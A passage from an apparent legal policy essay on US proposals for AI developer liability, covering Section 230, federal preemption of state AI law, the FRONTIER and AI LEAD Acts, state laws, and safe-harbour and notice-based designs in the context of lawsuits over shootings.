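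The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after it passed even if the harm occurred earlier, which raises fairness questions. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The tracking site PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill only as introduced. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

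Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would settle both questions. The law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists repeal of Section 230 among the act's key elements, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Repeal would go much further than the 2023 bill. It would remove protection from every site that hosts users' posts and, unless Congress replaced § 230(c)(2), bring back the Prodigy problem for all of them.

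### Proposals to limit state law

The White House has moved in the opposite direction with its March 2026 framework, which says states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. The framework is not binding, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But if Congress enacted that rule, it could affect the shooting suits more than anything in Section 230, because nearly all of their claims arise under state law.

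In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) observes that such a rule would remove the need to settle the Section 230 question for now, because the new standard would protect developers directly. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thinks the rule would serve a similar purpose. A developer would not have to show that someone else wrote the chatbot's answers, only that someone else committed the crime.

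It is unclear how far the protection would reach, because the framework would also preserve state laws of general application, such as those on negligence and aiding and abetting. Alston & Bird, another law firm, finds it unclear what the sentence is meant to override. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible protection to the one gun makers have. But the gun makers' statute allows suits over knowing violations of the law, and the White House's sentence has no such exception. Read literally, it might protect even a company whose managers had read the attacker's plan and left his account open. Congress would need to add an exception for knowing help to avoid that result.

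The proposal could also discourage monitoring. Tran expects narrow duties to survive, such as those in California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols. A state law requiring continuous monitoring would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for its users' actions.

Earlier attempts to block state law went further. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have shielded companies from all accountability under state law, according to an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides some of them.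 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these executive measures is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

The main House bill is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated a draft that would have banned certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but would preserve generally applicable laws. Victims could therefore still sue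 for negligence or aiding and abetting.

The act's own safety duties would not apply to either shooting. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with a biological weapon. It excludes publicly accessible information. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force. Democrats will control the House from January.

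In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty to design advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their bill would also override state AI laws. By September, the negotiators were again divided over how far to go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. A House Democrat has since drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any such bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects this to favour lighter regulation.

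### What the states have done

States have mostly regulated how developers behave and left liability for attacks to the courts. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices, which EPIC says drops important safety and testing requirements. California came closer to a liability rule with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Another California law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. That could help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs if California law governs their claims, but AB 316 does not attribute a model's "knowledge" to the company. In Florida, Attorney General Uthmeier wants the legislature to penalise companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes.

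### Choosing between the rules

Removing immunity altogether would be simple, and it would leave developers no reason to prefer a system that quotes dangerous pages over one trained to answer more safely. But Henderson and colleagues warn that broad liability could make some models impossible to offer, because no safeguard is perfect, and that a blanket exclusion might spread to other services that depend on Section 230. The risk to models depends on what plaintiffs must prove. If they still have to show negligence or knowing help, a careful developer without immunity mainly faces the cost of litigation. The risk to other services is real for ordinary websites that add an AI summary to other people's reviews. Neither the 2023 bill nor repeal would change the rule that knowledge strengthens an aiding-and-abetting claim.

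Immunity conditional on reasonable safeguards deals with the incentive more directly, because a company would have to monitor its model to qualify. Henderson and colleagues propose a safe harbour for developers that follow best practices against false statements. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) similarly suggests adjusting liability shields so that companies have to reduce harmful content. The safeguards are hard to define, because a vague standard would require a trial to apply and a detailed one would soon be out of date and might reward paperwork.

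*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make the licensed auditors who assess developers immune from suits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Extending this immunity to developers would protect a company that met every formal requirement but ignored an obvious danger. The AI LEAD Act would instead let a court consider compliance with safety rules without treating it as a complete defence. A better safe harbour would cover mistakes by a reasonable review system, but not a decision to keep helping someone after a reviewer had identified his plan.

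A notice-based duty would apply once someone told the developer about a problem. It works best for a false accusation that a model keeps repeating, although Henderson and colleagues note that there is often nothing to take down, because the model writes each answer afresh. They also warn that people might use false complaints to suppress the truth, much as Wilkinson feared in *Zeran*. In cases of violence, the future victims do not know about the chats, so they cannot send a notice. A relative or the police might send one, but usually only the company's own reviewers are able to. If the duty began only when they reported a problem, the company would have another reason not to employ them, unless the law also required a reasonable level of review.
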